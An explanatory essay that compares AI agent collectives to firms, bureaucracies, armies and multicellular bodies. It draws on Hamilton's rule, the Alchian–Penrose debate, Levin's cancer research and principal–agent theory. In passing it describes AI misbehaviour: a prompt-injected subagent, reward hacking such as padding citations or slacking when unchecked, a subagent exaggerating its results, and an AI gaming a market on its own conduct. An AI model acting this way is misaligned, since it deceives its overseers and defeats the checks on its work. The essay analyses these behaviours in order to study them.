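# Firms, Bureaucracies, Armies and Organisms as Models of AI Agent Collectives

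## What is compared, and how an analogy can predict

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, so that it can act as well as answer. Many AI systems now use several agents on one task. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, gives one piece to each of the others, the subagents, and combines the results. An agent collective is a set of AI agents whose joint work yields one result, with or without an orchestrator. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists large collectives of agents among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. It informally describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans.

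Agent collectives are new, so people compare them to more familiar collectives, such as firms, bureaucracies, armies and bodies made of cells. Each comparison comes with a different explanation of why the parts serve the whole. Kinship may explain why cells serve a body, but soldiers are usually not related to their general. Pay may explain why employees serve a firm, but cells are not paid. Subagents are neither selected kin nor paid employees, so it is unclear whether any of these explanations applies to them.

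### One task, from request to report

Suppose a city's transport department asks an AI system whether it could replace its diesel buses with electric ones within five years. The orchestrator divides the request into three questions: what the buses would cost to buy and run, whether the depots have enough power to charge them, and how the switch has gone in other cities. For each question it writes a prompt, the text that gives an AI agent its role and task for one run. The first prompt might tell a subagent to act as a fleet analyst, compare costs over twelve years and return one page with sources.

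Three subagents start work. Each has its own context, meaning everything it can read at a given moment: its prompt, the documents it has opened, its search results and its notes so far. The cost subagent may read forty documents and send the orchestrator a one-page summary. The depot subagent sees neither the documents nor the summary. Suppose the cost estimate uses the cheapest electricity tariff, for slow overnight charging, while the depot estimate provides for fast charging between shifts, because the timetable keeps the buses out late. Each estimate is sound on its own, but the orchestrator merges them into a report that prices electricity for slow charging and plans the depot's cables for fast charging.

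All four agents may well run on the same model, in which case they share the same weights, the numbers set in training. The fleet analyst and the depot engineer then differ only in their prompts, in what has entered their contexts since, and in the randomness with which language models pick words. Swapping their prompts before the run would swap their roles. A designer can also choose a smaller, cheaper model for some of the subagents, and then the weights differ too. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so whatever a subagent found out about bus depots is lost with its context unless a person or program saved it.

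### What holds the parts together

The cells of a body descend from one fertilized egg and carry almost the same genes. No descendant of a skin cell outlives the body, but the skin cell helps keep alive the egg or sperm cells that pass on the same genes, so a gene that makes skin cells cooperate can spread. Biologists measure this genetic tie as relatedness, which is how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share the gene that governs a behavior. Hamilton's rule gives how closely related two individuals must be for natural selection to favor a particular sacrifice by one for the other. The cellular analogy is the claim that we can understand agent collectives as we understand the cells of a body, or that we should build them to work that way. In this analogy, shared weights correspond to shared genes, and the fleet analyst and the depot engineer correspond to skin and liver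 cells.

Economists start with a principal that gives a task to a delegate with different interests. (They usually call the delegate an "agent", which is easy to confuse with an AI agent.) Pay, and the prospect of losing it, brings the delegate's interests closer to the principal's. This works less well when the principal cannot watch the work, a problem economists call hidden action. The agency loss is the difference between what the principal would get from a perfectly faithful delegate and what it actually gets. An economist who looked at the bus report would worry about whether the subagent really read the forty documents.

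Firms and bureaucracies pay people, but organizational theorists also explain cooperation by aims that members come to share, a hierarchy that divides the work, and routines that let one department rely on another. Staff who all want the same result can still know different things, which gives them a team problem. The mismatch between the tariff and the chargers is an example, because nobody slacked or had a rival aim.

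Armies have most of this and add rank, drill and a duty to obey. Orders become outdated when the enemy does something unexpected, so a commander may also state an order's purpose, called the commander's intent, to let subordinates adapt when the plan fails. In the bus example, the depot subagent's prompt would then include both the question and the reason the city wants an answer.

These models overlap. An army is an organization, and a firm contains many principals and delegates. Several models can also fit the same system, such as an ant colony. Foragers that find food lay a scent trail, others follow and strengthen it, and trails to exhausted patches fade. An economist may treat the strength of the scent as a price, which draws labor to where it earns most. A biologist may call the colony a superorganism and compare its ants to cells. A cognitive scientist may see the trails as memory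 and the way workers spread over the ground as attention. All three descriptions predict that the colony will find the food again if it is moved, so the colony's success in doing so gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The choice of description matters more when the descriptions lead to different verdicts. An economist might consider a firm run entirely by AI agents sound because it obeys the law, responds to prices and earns a return. A biologist might notice that every department of the same firm runs on copies of one model and worry that a single flaw could disable them all, as one disease could destroy the crop in a region that plants a single variety of wheat.

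### The part of an analogy that is still open

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided such comparisons into three parts. One of her examples was the model of a gas as a swarm of billiard balls. Balls and gas molecules both move and collide, and known similarities like these make up the positive analogy. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as the balls having colors, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of billiard balls that molecules are not yet known to either share or lack. Only the neutral analogy can yield a new prediction, because deriving a known similarity from the model adds nothing, and inferring a similarity where there is a known difference gives a false result.

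But she asked for more than a count of similarities. The model's properties must be causally connected, and the known differences must not include the cause of the property being predicted. The cellular analogy has trouble meeting this condition. Its positive side includes a common code and specialized parts, but on its negative side, subagents do not breed and have no ancestry in which uncooperative lines died out. In bodies, that kind of history is what turned shared genes into cooperation, so an argument from shared weights to loyal subagents leaves out the cause. The conclusion might still be true, since training could supply another cause, but then the evidence has to come from experiments on AI agents.

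### An older quarrel: do firms evolve?

Economists had much the same argument about firms in the 1950s. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that under uncertainty no firm can know which action will bring the largest profit. He therefore based his explanation on market selection rather than on firms' choices. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended.

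In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travelers will still be moving, even though none of the travelers knows. If the stations move to another road, the traffic pattern changes even though no traveler has changed course. Alchian then added people who copy whatever seems to have worked, and who sometimes copy it badly and discover something new by accident. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

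The argument does yield forecasts. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that he does not adjust his workforce. Alchian expected the average firm to end up with less labor per unit of capital anyway, because firms that already used little labor now have lower costs and a better chance of survival. The standard theory, in which employers calculate and adjust, predicts the same average. The theories differ about individual firms, since in Alchian's model the population of firms can change without any single firm changing. A researcher can therefore tell the theories apart by following individual firms, but not from the industry average alone.

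Alchian also warned against treating success as proof of skill. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early leader's score is level with the other player's. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm may likewise have lasted a century by luck, and nobody can judge whether it did without knowing how many firms started out. The same caution applies to an arrangement of AI agents that performs best among hundreds its designers have tried.

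Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, objected in the *American Economic Review* in 1952. Part of her argument, which the blog post *Economics and Biology* (2020) quotes at length, concerned reproduction. Darwin derived the struggle for existence from the fact that organisms tend to multiply geometrically while their numbers stay more or less constant. Firms do not reproduce, so something else must explain why more of them keep appearing than can survive. In economics, the explanation is the wish to make money. If people act at random, as Alchian's travelers do, nothing creates the competition that is supposed to select among firms.

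Penrose also objected that biological analogies leave out human choice. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she accepted analogies that merely enliven a dull analysis but held explanatory ones to a higher standard: there must be some reason to believe that the two series of events share enough for the explanation of one to account, at least in part, for the other. Owners deliberately seek profit, and she argued that the biology should be dropped if it has no room for that. She added that talk of natural laws makes the growth of firms seem inevitable and draws attention away from public policy.

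Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biology. He explained that readers of an earlier draft had urged him to add the comparison as an aid to understanding (Levallois 2008, *One Analogy Can Hide Another*). Levallois suspects that this was an easy way out, but he also finds that the argument is chiefly statistical and takes its logic from the physics of large numbers of particles. By Hesse's standard, Alchian's reply considerably weakens the case for the analogy, because if the forecast about wages follows from statistics alone, biological natural selection did not help to predict it.

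Penrose later wrote a theory of how firms grow. *Edith Penrose* (Langlois, 2024) describes the firm in this theory as an administrative organization that uses its resources according to its own plans. Late in life, Penrose warmed to evolutionary economics and told Geoffrey Hodgson, one of its leading figures, that she had revised her opinion.

Penrose's two objections do not apply equally to AI systems. A developer can copy a model's weights exactly, which nobody can do with a firm. But in the bus example, the orchestrator, or the person who configured it, decides how many subagents to start, so subagents do not multiply according to how well they did. Penrose could also point to the businessman's search for profit, and it is much less clear what takes its place in a subagent.

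### Selection with AI agents included

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, puts AI agents inside an evolutionary account of firms. In his scheme a person or firm corresponds to a gene or cell, the success of a firm to the fitness of an organism, and learning and social transmission to genetic replication. Routines, the stored know-how of an organization, play the part of genes. The core of the framework is the Price equation, which divides evolutionary change into what happens between groups and what happens inside them:

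w̄ · Δπ = Cov(w_g, π_g) + E[Cov(w_i, π_i)]

Here π is the trait or performance being studied, and Δπ is the change in its average. Fitness, w, is how strongly a group g or a member i carries over into the next period, and w̄ is average fitness. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and E is an average over the groups.

The two terms can have opposite signs, as an invented example shows. Take two firms of four employees, and score an employee who shares knowledge as 1 and one who hoards it as 0. The first firm has three sharers and one hoarder, and the second has one sharer and three hoarders. In the first firm, three newcomers copy each sharer and four copy the hoarder. In the second, no newcomers copy the sharer and one copies each hoarder. Hoarders are copied more than sharers in both firms, so the second term is negative (−0.1875). But the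 firm with more sharers grows much faster, so the first term is positive and larger (0.3125), and sharers rise from four of the eight original employees to nine of the sixteen newcomers.

Harré splits the second term into a part for humans and a part for AI agents, and adds cross terms in which the fitness of one kind varies with the performance of the other. He prefers this form of the equation because it uses only covariances and requires no assumptions about causes. This makes the equation very general, but it rules out little, since the terms could have been filled in just as well if the sharers had declined. It adds almost nothing when applied to a single bus report, because three subagents that run once and leave no copies all have the same fitness, and the covariance among them is zero. Selection comes later, if developers keep the prompts and models that scored well and drop the others.

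Some people who want an evolutionary theory of the firm oppose comparing routines to genes. Stoelhorst (2005) keeps Darwin's general principles and tests them on a crucial episode in the history of the chipmaker Intel, but advises against analogies that borrow the mechanisms of biological reproduction.

### Where the models disagree

A model gains support when it predicts something that another model rules out and the prediction comes true. It gains less when someone fits it to the result afterwards, because a person with enough freedom to choose what corresponds to what can match a body, a firm or an army to almost anything a group of AI agents does.

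The bus task could test these analogies in several ways. One could tell some subagents that a reviewer will check their sources, and tell others that nobody will. If hidden action is the problem, the unchecked subagents should do less careful work. If subagents are like healthy cells, which do not work for a reward, the warning should make little difference. One could also leave the checks unchanged and add two sentences to every prompt, explaining why the city is asking and what the other subagents are working on. The organizational and military models predict that the tariff in the resulting report will match the chargers. A model based only on reward gives no reason to expect any change, since the two sentences don't alter any subagent's reward.

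But a forecast can come true for the wrong reason. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about offices and armies. A subagent that grows careless when nobody checks its work may be reproducing a pattern from those texts rather than acting to save effort. The economic model would then be wrong about the cause of the behavior it predicted, and changing the rewards might not fix it. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to vary the rewards and the office language in the prompt separately.

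## How a body keeps its cells working for it

Biologists explain the cooperation of cells in two ways, and the cellular analogy's predictions about AI depend on which explanation is used. The evolutionary explanation is that cells help one another because they carry the same genes, so by analogy, sharing weights should do a lot to make subagents cooperate. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, places more emphasis on the signals that pass between cells while the body is alive. Applying his explanation to AI means looking at the messages that subagents exchange.

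### Hamilton's rule and the single cell

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors a gene that makes its carrier help others at its own expense. The gene spreads if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Suppose a helpful act costs 1 and brings the recipient 3. Between full siblings r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5, which is more than 1, and the gene spreads. Between half-siblings r is 1/4 and rb is only 0.75, so it doesn't. Between clones r is 1, and the gene spreads whenever b is greater than c.

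Relatedness (r) compares a relative's chance of carrying a gene with a stranger's. If 20% of a population carries the gene, a stranger has a 20% chance of carrying it. A carrier's full sibling has a 50% chance of having inherited the same copy, and otherwise has the same 20% chance as a stranger, for a total of 60%. That is halfway between 20% and 100%, so r for full siblings is 1/2.

A body that grows from one fertilized egg consists of clones, so the relatedness between its cells, r, stays at 1 until mutations occur. If four unrelated cells had founded the body instead, each producing a quarter of it, a cell that helped others at random would help a descendant of its own founder only one time in four. Relatedness would then be 1/4, and selection would no longer favor an act that lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3.

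Some organisms do form from many founding cells. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) notes that slime molds come together from separate cells, whereas the ancestors of animals became multicellular when dividing cells failed to separate. When slime mold cells run out of food, they crawl together, and some of them die to form a stalk that lifts the others off the ground as spores. A strain that leaves other strains to form the stalk gains at their expense.

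Growing from a single cell also removes cheating cells in every generation. A mutation that makes a liver cell multiply at its neighbors' expense normally disappears when the body dies. If the mutation occurs in a cell that produces eggs or sperm, a child that inherits it carries it in every cell. The mutant cells then have no normal cells to exploit, and the child as a whole does worse than its rivals.

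Within one lifetime, however, being nearly identical is not enough to keep cells cooperating. The r in Hamilton's rule measures relatedness at the gene that governs the behavior, not across the rest of the genome. Suppose every cell in a tissue gives up 1 unit to provide its neighbors with 3, and receives 3 from them, for a net gain of 2. A mutant that stops contributing still receives 3, so it multiplies faster than the cells around it, even if its DNA differs from theirs by one letter in billions. For example, a one-letter change in KRAS, a gene that helps control cell division, can leave its protein permanently switched on, and many human cancers carry such a change.

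In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis (2015) argues that every large cooperative system needs several overlapping layers of checks, even if its parts are identical. She adds that a body suppresses cheating by its cells only strongly enough, and for long enough, to reach reproductive age. According to Capp and colleagues, some of the body's defenses reduce the number of mutations and others reduce the advantage a mutant can gain. Immune cells that kill abnormal cells are one such defense.

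### Five kinds of cooperation, and how cells cheat on them

In *Cancer across the tree of life* (2015), Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues divide cell cooperation into five "foundations of multicellularity" and match each with a form of cheating. They define cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheating cell an advantage in survival or reproduction. The word does not imply that the cell follows a strategy.

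| Foundation | What healthy cells do | What cheating cells do |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation inhibition | Divide only when the body needs new cells | Divide without limit |
| Controlled cell death | Die when they are damaged, infected or no longer needed | Survive when they should die |
| Division of labor | Specialize, for example as skin or liver | Lose their specialization and form disorganized masses |
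| Resource allocation | Share oxygen and nutrients | Draw in extra blood vessels and use up more than their share |
| Care of the shared environment | Clear away waste and maintain the material between cells | Break that material down, which lets a tumor invade |

Healthy bodies enforce these rules with built-in controls. For example, a cell that starts dividing when it should not may trigger a mechanism that kills it or permanently stops it from dividing.

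Aktipis and colleagues looked across the tree of life for breakdowns in cooperation between cells. Complex bodies evolved independently at least seven times, in animals, plants, fungi and several groups of algae. In every form of multicellular life, they found reports of cells that had lost their specialization. This suggests that multicellular life in general is prone to such breakdowns, not just animals.

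Their survey also shows how much a body's controls on its cells matter. Larger animals have more cells and more cell divisions, so they have more chances of a cancerous mutation. Yet whales and elephants get less cancer than their size would suggest. In more than 380 post-mortems of naked mole rats from laboratory colonies, nobody found a malignant tumor. Shared genes alone can't explain these differences, because an elephant's cells are no more closely related to each other than a mouse's. Large and long-lived animals presumably have stronger defenses against cancer.

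Cells that cheat the body can still cooperate with each other. Capp and colleagues describe tumors in which cancer cells help one another. In one breast cancer experiment, a line of tumor cells could grow only with Wnt1, a signaling protein that a different line released. Some of this help may be accidental, since a cell that draws in a blood vessel for itself also feeds the cells next to it. Apart from a few cancers that spread between animals, groups of cooperating cancer cells die with their host, so they have to arise anew in each body.

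### Levin's account of cancer

Levin starts from cases where a group of cells corrects an error that no single cell could detect. If an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses part of a leg, the remaining cells rebuild what is missing and then stop. In newts, a small kidney tube is normally eight to ten cells around. When experimenters gave the cells extra copies of the genome, the cells became larger and fewer of them formed the tube. At the largest size, a single cell bent around on itself and left the usual channel in the middle. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, take this as evidence that cells work toward an anatomical goal and can reach it by different means.

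A "goal" here is a state that a system acts to restore, as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature without being aware of it. A system's "cognitive light cone", in Levin's term, is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. A single cell regulates things like its acidity and food supply, over thousandths of a millimeter and a few minutes. The cells of an axolotl's leg together maintain the whole leg, which is a far larger and longer-lasting goal.

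According to Levin, cells combine their small goals into larger ones largely through electrical signals. Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane, and many neighboring cells are connected by gap junctions, channels that run directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. Charged particles pass through these channels, so a change of voltage in one cell can affect others. He holds that the pattern of voltages across a tissue stores the shape that the cells are to build. By changing the pattern, his laboratory has produced two-headed flatworms without editing any genes.

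A cell can then become cancerous when an oncogene (a gene that can cause cancer) or lasting stress cuts it off from the network of signals that carry the larger goal. It goes back to mostly feeding, moving and dividing, as its single-celled ancestors did, and the body around it becomes only surroundings to exploit. Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) write in *From Cancer to AI Alignment* that cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones and "just have smaller selves", which no longer include the rest of the body.

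Levin's account is compatible with Hamilton's rule. Evolution could explain why cells have such a signaling system, and Levin could be right about how it works from day to day. But the two accounts suggest different treatments for tumors. If a tumor is a line of mutants outgrowing its neighbors, the obvious remedy is to kill it or hold it back. If its cells have lost contact, restoring the right signals should make them behave normally again, even though they still carry the mutation.

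### What the frog experiments found

Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested whether the voltage of distant cells influences tumors. Using sixteen-cell frog embryos, they injected one cell with RNA for a cancer-causing protein, which produces tumor-like growths in up to half of embryos. They injected another cell, well away from the first, with RNA for a channel that lets potassium out, making the cell's interior more negative. Later in development, they counted the embryos with growths.

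The distant channel reduced the number of embryos with growths by 29% for one oncogene, Gli1. For another, Xrel3, the reduction was 35% according to the paper's text and 39% according to a figure legend. If 50 in 100 untreated embryos had growths, about 30 to 35 in 100 treated ones would have them. For KRAS, the researchers instead raised the chloride level in the water, which makes cells more negative through channels they already have. This reduced the number of embryos with growths by 37.5%. Each comparison involved 225 to 349 embryos.

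Many of the embryos without growths still contained plenty of the cancer-causing protein, so the oncogene was not enough to produce a growth. The electrical state of cells elsewhere in the body also affected whether one formed, as Levin's account predicts.

The likely mechanism fits the account less well. Chernet and Levin blocked several possible routes for the signal one at a time, and the results pointed to butyrate, which bacteria in the embryo produce and which can slow cell division. One antibiotic that kills such bacteria raised the number of embryos with growths by 32%. They suggest that bacteria avoid the more negative cells and gather near the future tumor, where their butyrate holds back its growth. They could not track butyrate in a living embryo, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the experiment shows that distant tissue can affect a tumor, but not that the tumor's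 cells regained access to a plan for the body, because butyrate would have slowed them down without one.

In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) injected the KRAS oncogene together with two dyes, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one too large. In all five embryos they examined, the small dye had spread from the injected cells' descendants into the surrounding tissue, so these tumors were still connected to that tissue through gap junctions.

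The researchers then blocked gap junctions in some embryos and added permanently open ones in others. Blocking reduced the incidence of tumors by about 6% when it affected the tumor's side of the embryo or the whole embryo, and by 15.8% when it affected only the far side. Adding open junctions across the embryo, or away from the tumor, raised the incidence by 6 to 11%. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if tumors resulted from lost connections.

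Other evidence is mixed. Most human tumor cells make fewer gap junctions than healthy cells, and mice lacking one of the proteins that form these junctions had 25 times the usual rate of spontaneous liver tumors. Yet some breast cancers and melanomas use gap junctions to spread. Chernet, Fields and Levin concluded that the pattern of connections matters, and that suppressing tumors may require isolating cells from each other in particular places. That claim is more complicated than "cancer is disconnection" and harder to apply to other kinds of systems. Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin nevertheless wrote in 2026 that tumors begin when cells become disconnected from the body's electrical network.

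A later experiment supports the idea that electrical changes can undo a tumor. In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016) gave tadpole cells channels and pumps that respond to light. They used light to make the cells more negative, which prevented KRAS growths and made existing ones regress.

All of these frog studies come from Levin's laboratory, and they concern tumor-like growths in embryos, which are already shaping tissue. In *Cancer*, Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), who work outside that laboratory, reviewed the wider evidence, including some of Levin's frog work. They screened 358 publications and found 26 that met their criteria. These studies consistently associate a less negative voltage with cell division, invasion and resistance to treatment. In one measurement, human liver cancer stem cells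 were at −7 millivolts and healthy cells at −23.

Desoyer and colleagues think voltage is an important part of tumor biology, but they treat its causal role as an open question. Voltage could drive a cancer, be a condition that a cancer needs, or merely reflect what other processes have done to the cell. They also note that few good comparisons between types of tumor exist. The more traditional view, as Capp and colleagues describe it, is still that cancer cells are mutants that cheat. Most of the frog results are compatible with that view, since a mutant's surroundings can affect how well it grows. So the experiments establish that voltage influences tumors, but not whether cancer is a case of withdrawal or cheating.

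### From tumors to AI alignment

Lyons and colleagues apply this account of cancer to aligning AI with human interests. They consider an economy that humans and AI systems share, rather than subagents under an orchestrator, and they report no experiments on AI.

Lyons and colleagues begin by equating misalignment with what economists call an externality, an effect that one party imposes on another without the other's agreement. In their example, Alice's noisy parties keep her neighbor Bob awake. If the parties are worth $10 to her and his sleep is worth $20 to him, he can pay her $15 to stop, and each is $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 and his sleep is worth $10, he would rather put up with the noise than pay enough to end it. Because a perfectly rational Bob has made a choice in both cases, they conclude that economics, which assumes rational people, has no way to define an externality.

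Their solution is to limit what an agent can make choices about. They define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone, so the agent can't regulate it. A tumor fits this definition because it harms the body and the body can't control it.

Lyons and colleagues then compare the electrical signals in a body to prices in an economy. When someone's bread goes moldy and he buys another loaf, he pushes up the price very slightly, and other people buy a little less. They adjust to his problem without knowing about it. People do harm when no price prompts them to avoid it, as often happens with pollution. Lyons and colleagues infer that the way to align AI systems is to connect them to such shared signals. They think it doesn't matter whether an AI's values match ours.

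Lyons and colleagues call the practical version an "alignment compiler". It is based on a proposal for central banks in which traders buy and sell contracts on the future level of national spending. If the price shows that traders expect too much spending, the bank tightens policy until the price returns to the target. The bank can then steer the economy without a detailed model of it. In an alignment compiler, people and AI systems would trade contracts on outcomes that people want, and trades could trigger corrective action automatically. Since traders lose money on false beliefs, they expect an AI to reveal what people would have to do to get it to behave well.

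The argument about Alice and Bob is disputable because it treats the cost of making a deal like any other cost. If Bob would have to spend $12 on a lawyer to secure a bargain that creates only $10 of value, he will give up. Lyons and colleagues would have to say that Bob has rationally chosen the noise, but many economists would say that the noise is still an externality.

A more serious problem is that the new definition depends on what the victim can do. Lyons and colleagues say that a storm is not an externality for someone who can insure against it. By the same reasoning, an AI that stole from a fully insured person would impose no externality on them. Most people would still call the AI misaligned, because they are judging its conduct rather than the victim's ability to cope.

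Giving an AI a larger cognitive light cone also does not help if the AI uses what it knows against people. A con artist may follow his victim's finances more closely than the victim does. Signals of distress lead to cooperation only if the receiver responds by helping. Cells respond that way because, over many generations, bodies with unresponsive cells left fewer descendants. Levin's account relies on this evolutionary explanation, and an AI has no such ancestry. Shoppers respond to the price of bread because they have limited money. Lyons and colleagues assume that an AI will have interests that a market can reward, but they do not say where those interests would come from.

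An AI could also manipulate the market, because it has a great deal of control over its own behavior. It could bet that it will misbehave, then misbehave and collect. Contracts on national spending work, if they do, because no trader can change that spending much and a statistical office publishes the result. For an AI's behavior, someone would have to decide which outcomes count as good and measure them, which brings back the question about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

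Pezzulo and Levin declare in their paper that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology.

### What the cellular analogy predicts for groups of AI agents

If shared weights correspond to shared genes, Hamilton's rule suggests that copies of one model will cooperate better with each other than with copies of a different model. Neither Hamilton nor Aktipis nor Capp and colleagues drew this inference. At first sight, AI agents should cooperate even better than cells, because a developer can copy weights exactly, whereas cells mutate.

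But Hamilton's rule is about whatever governs the behavior, and in a subagent that includes the prompt and the rest of the context. Suppose the cost subagent in the bus example opens a web page with a hidden instruction to favor one manufacturer. Its weights still match those of the depot subagent, but the instruction now governs part of what it does. The cost subagent is now like the mutant cell that differs from its neighbors by one letter. A more careful forecast is that copies will stop cooperating when their contexts differ in the wrong way, however similar they are otherwise. Aktipis makes the general claim that identical parts need layered checks, and applying it to AI agents is a further inference.

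Identical agents also do not necessarily help each other. If every subagent is prompted to secure as much of a shared search budget as it can, identical subagents will compete for it in identical ways. AI agents lack the cells' history of selection, and only experiments on copies of one model can show whether anything else makes them help each other.

Levin's account implies instead that parts with narrow goals will serve the whole for as long as the right signals reach them. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) makes the general claim that the parts of a decentralized system need not know, understand or endorse its overall goal. One of its examples is an electrical grid. When people use more power than the generators supply, the frequency of the current falls, and each generator responds by producing more, without needing a measurement of total demand. Lyons and colleagues make a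 similar claim about people and AI systems in one economy.

Applying this to subagents under an orchestrator is again an inference, and a difficult one. The argument about virtual governors concerns systems in which no part represents the overall goal, but an orchestrator has read the user's request, so the argument may fit groups without an orchestrator better. It also requires a signal that changes when something goes wrong in the whole system. The bus example had no such signal, because nothing reached the depot subagent when the cost subagent assumed slow overnight charging.

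One could test such a signal by giving each subagent a running measure of how much the charging speeds assumed in the estimates differ. The subagents would be told to keep this measure low, but not what the city wants. If the finished report uses one charging speed throughout, narrow goals and a signal were enough. If the subagents lower the measure in a way that makes the report useless, such as by leaving out charging speeds, they also needed to know the purpose.

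The two accounts also predict different failures. Lyons and colleagues say that an agent becomes misaligned when shared signals no longer cover the effects of its actions. The inferred equivalent for a subagent is withdrawal, in which it does its own piece of the task competently and ignores the rest. Withdrawal should follow a loss of contact, such as a missing message or a context that no longer includes the original request, and it should end when someone restores the contact. The mismatch in the bus report looks like withdrawal, since neither subagent gained anything from it. In the frog experiments with gap junctions, however, more connection led to more tumors. Connecting every subagent to every other could likewise spread an error that would otherwise have stayed local.

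Cheating should look different. A subagent might start needless helpers, keep running after its work is done, abandon its role, use up the shared budget or fill shared files with junk. These faults correspond roughly to the five in the table, but by Aktipis and colleagues' definition, a fault is cheating only if it gives the subagent an advantage in survival or reproduction. A subagent that runs only once can gain no such advantage, so the evolutionary account predicts cheating mainly where developers select prompts and models by their scores. Under that selection, a subagent that exaggerated its results would leave more copies than an honest one, and restoring its contact with the other subagents would not stop it from exaggerating.

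## Principal–agent economics: delegating work one cannot watch

Biologists trace cheating to an advantage in reproduction, while economists trace it to the effort of doing a job well. The delegate makes that effort but most of the benefit goes to the principal, so a delegate whose work the principal can't observe has a reason to do less than the principal wants. Economists call this problem hidden action or moral hazard.

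Hidden information, or adverse selection, arises before the work begins, when the delegate knows something about itself or its product that the principal doesn't. The seller of a used car, for example, usually knows whether it tends to break down. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer only a middling price, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the average quality of the cars left on the market falls.

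Both problems could come up in the bus example if the orchestrator bought the depot study from another company's AI agent. The company may know from its own tests that its model is poor at electrical engineering, which is hidden information. Once it has the order, it might run a cheaper model than the customer expects, which is hidden action. Companies often charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text, so a seller who switches to a cheaper model may charge the same fee and keep the savings. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) mentions work by Saig and colleagues on contracts that remove this incentive.

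### A bonus for unseen effort

In the standard model, as *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents it, the principal offers a contract, and the delegate then chooses whichever action leaves it best off. The principal sees only the outcome, which depends partly on luck, so the contract can tie pay to outcomes but not to actions.

Suppose the owner of a gold mine hires a prospector. A successful search brings in 2,000 and a failed one 500. The prospector succeeds one time in three if he takes it easy and two times in three if he works hard, but working hard is as bad for him as losing 30. He has no savings, so the owner can't fine him for failing, and the lowest possible wage is zero.

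Under a flat wage, the prospector gains nothing by working hard. The owner may as well set the wage at zero, and can expect a third of 2,000 plus two thirds of 500, which is 1,000. Hard work would raise the expected revenue to 1,500, far more than its cost of 30. To get it, the owner can offer a bonus b for success. The prospector works hard if

(2/3)b − 30 ≥ (1/3)b

which holds when b is at least 90. (At exactly 90 he is indifferent, and economists usually assume that he then does what the owner wants.) The owner pays the bonus two times in three, or 60 on average, and keeps 1,440. The prospector has 30 left after the cost of his effort, which economists call a rent.

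If the owner could watch him, she could pay 30 for hard work and nothing for anything less, and she would keep the whole 1,470 that they now share. Her agency loss is therefore 30 with the best bonus and 470 with the flat wage. With the bonus in place, she would spend up to 30 on watching him.

The rent exists because she can't fine the prospector. If she could, she would pay him 60 for success and charge him 30 for failure. Hard work would then bring him 30 on average, just enough to cover its cost, while taking it easy would bring him zero on average.

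Some of the loss can also come from worthwhile work that nobody does. Suppose a poorer mine yields 650 after a successful search and 500 after a failed one. Hard work would add 50 to the expected revenue at a cost of 30, so it is worth doing. But the owner would still have to pay 60 on average to get hard work, more than the 50 she would gain, so she won't pay for it.

The mine example comes from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), which sets effort at 10 and the bonus at 100, leaving the owner about 1,433. If the effort costs the delegate 10, a bonus of 30 would be enough, and the owner would keep 1,480.

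### When the principal can measure only part of the work

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that tying pay closely to performance on a task the principal can measure makes the delegate work harder at that task but draws effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more test practice and less of whatever the tests leave out.

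In one version of their model, the delegate finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task he spends it on, and he is willing to work some hours for a flat wage. If the principal adds even a small bonus for one task, the delegate earns more by working on that task than on any other, so he moves all his hours to it. A principal who needs two tasks done but can measure only one therefore does best to offer no bonus. This may explain why many employers pay a plain salary even when they could measure part of the work.

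AI developers have a related problem, reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs an online shop. Because profit is easier to measure than ethical conduct, the agent may make money by dubious means. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system will often push variables that its objective omits to extreme values. In the bus example, a cost subagent scored on the number of sources it cites could list all forty documents after reading only a few.

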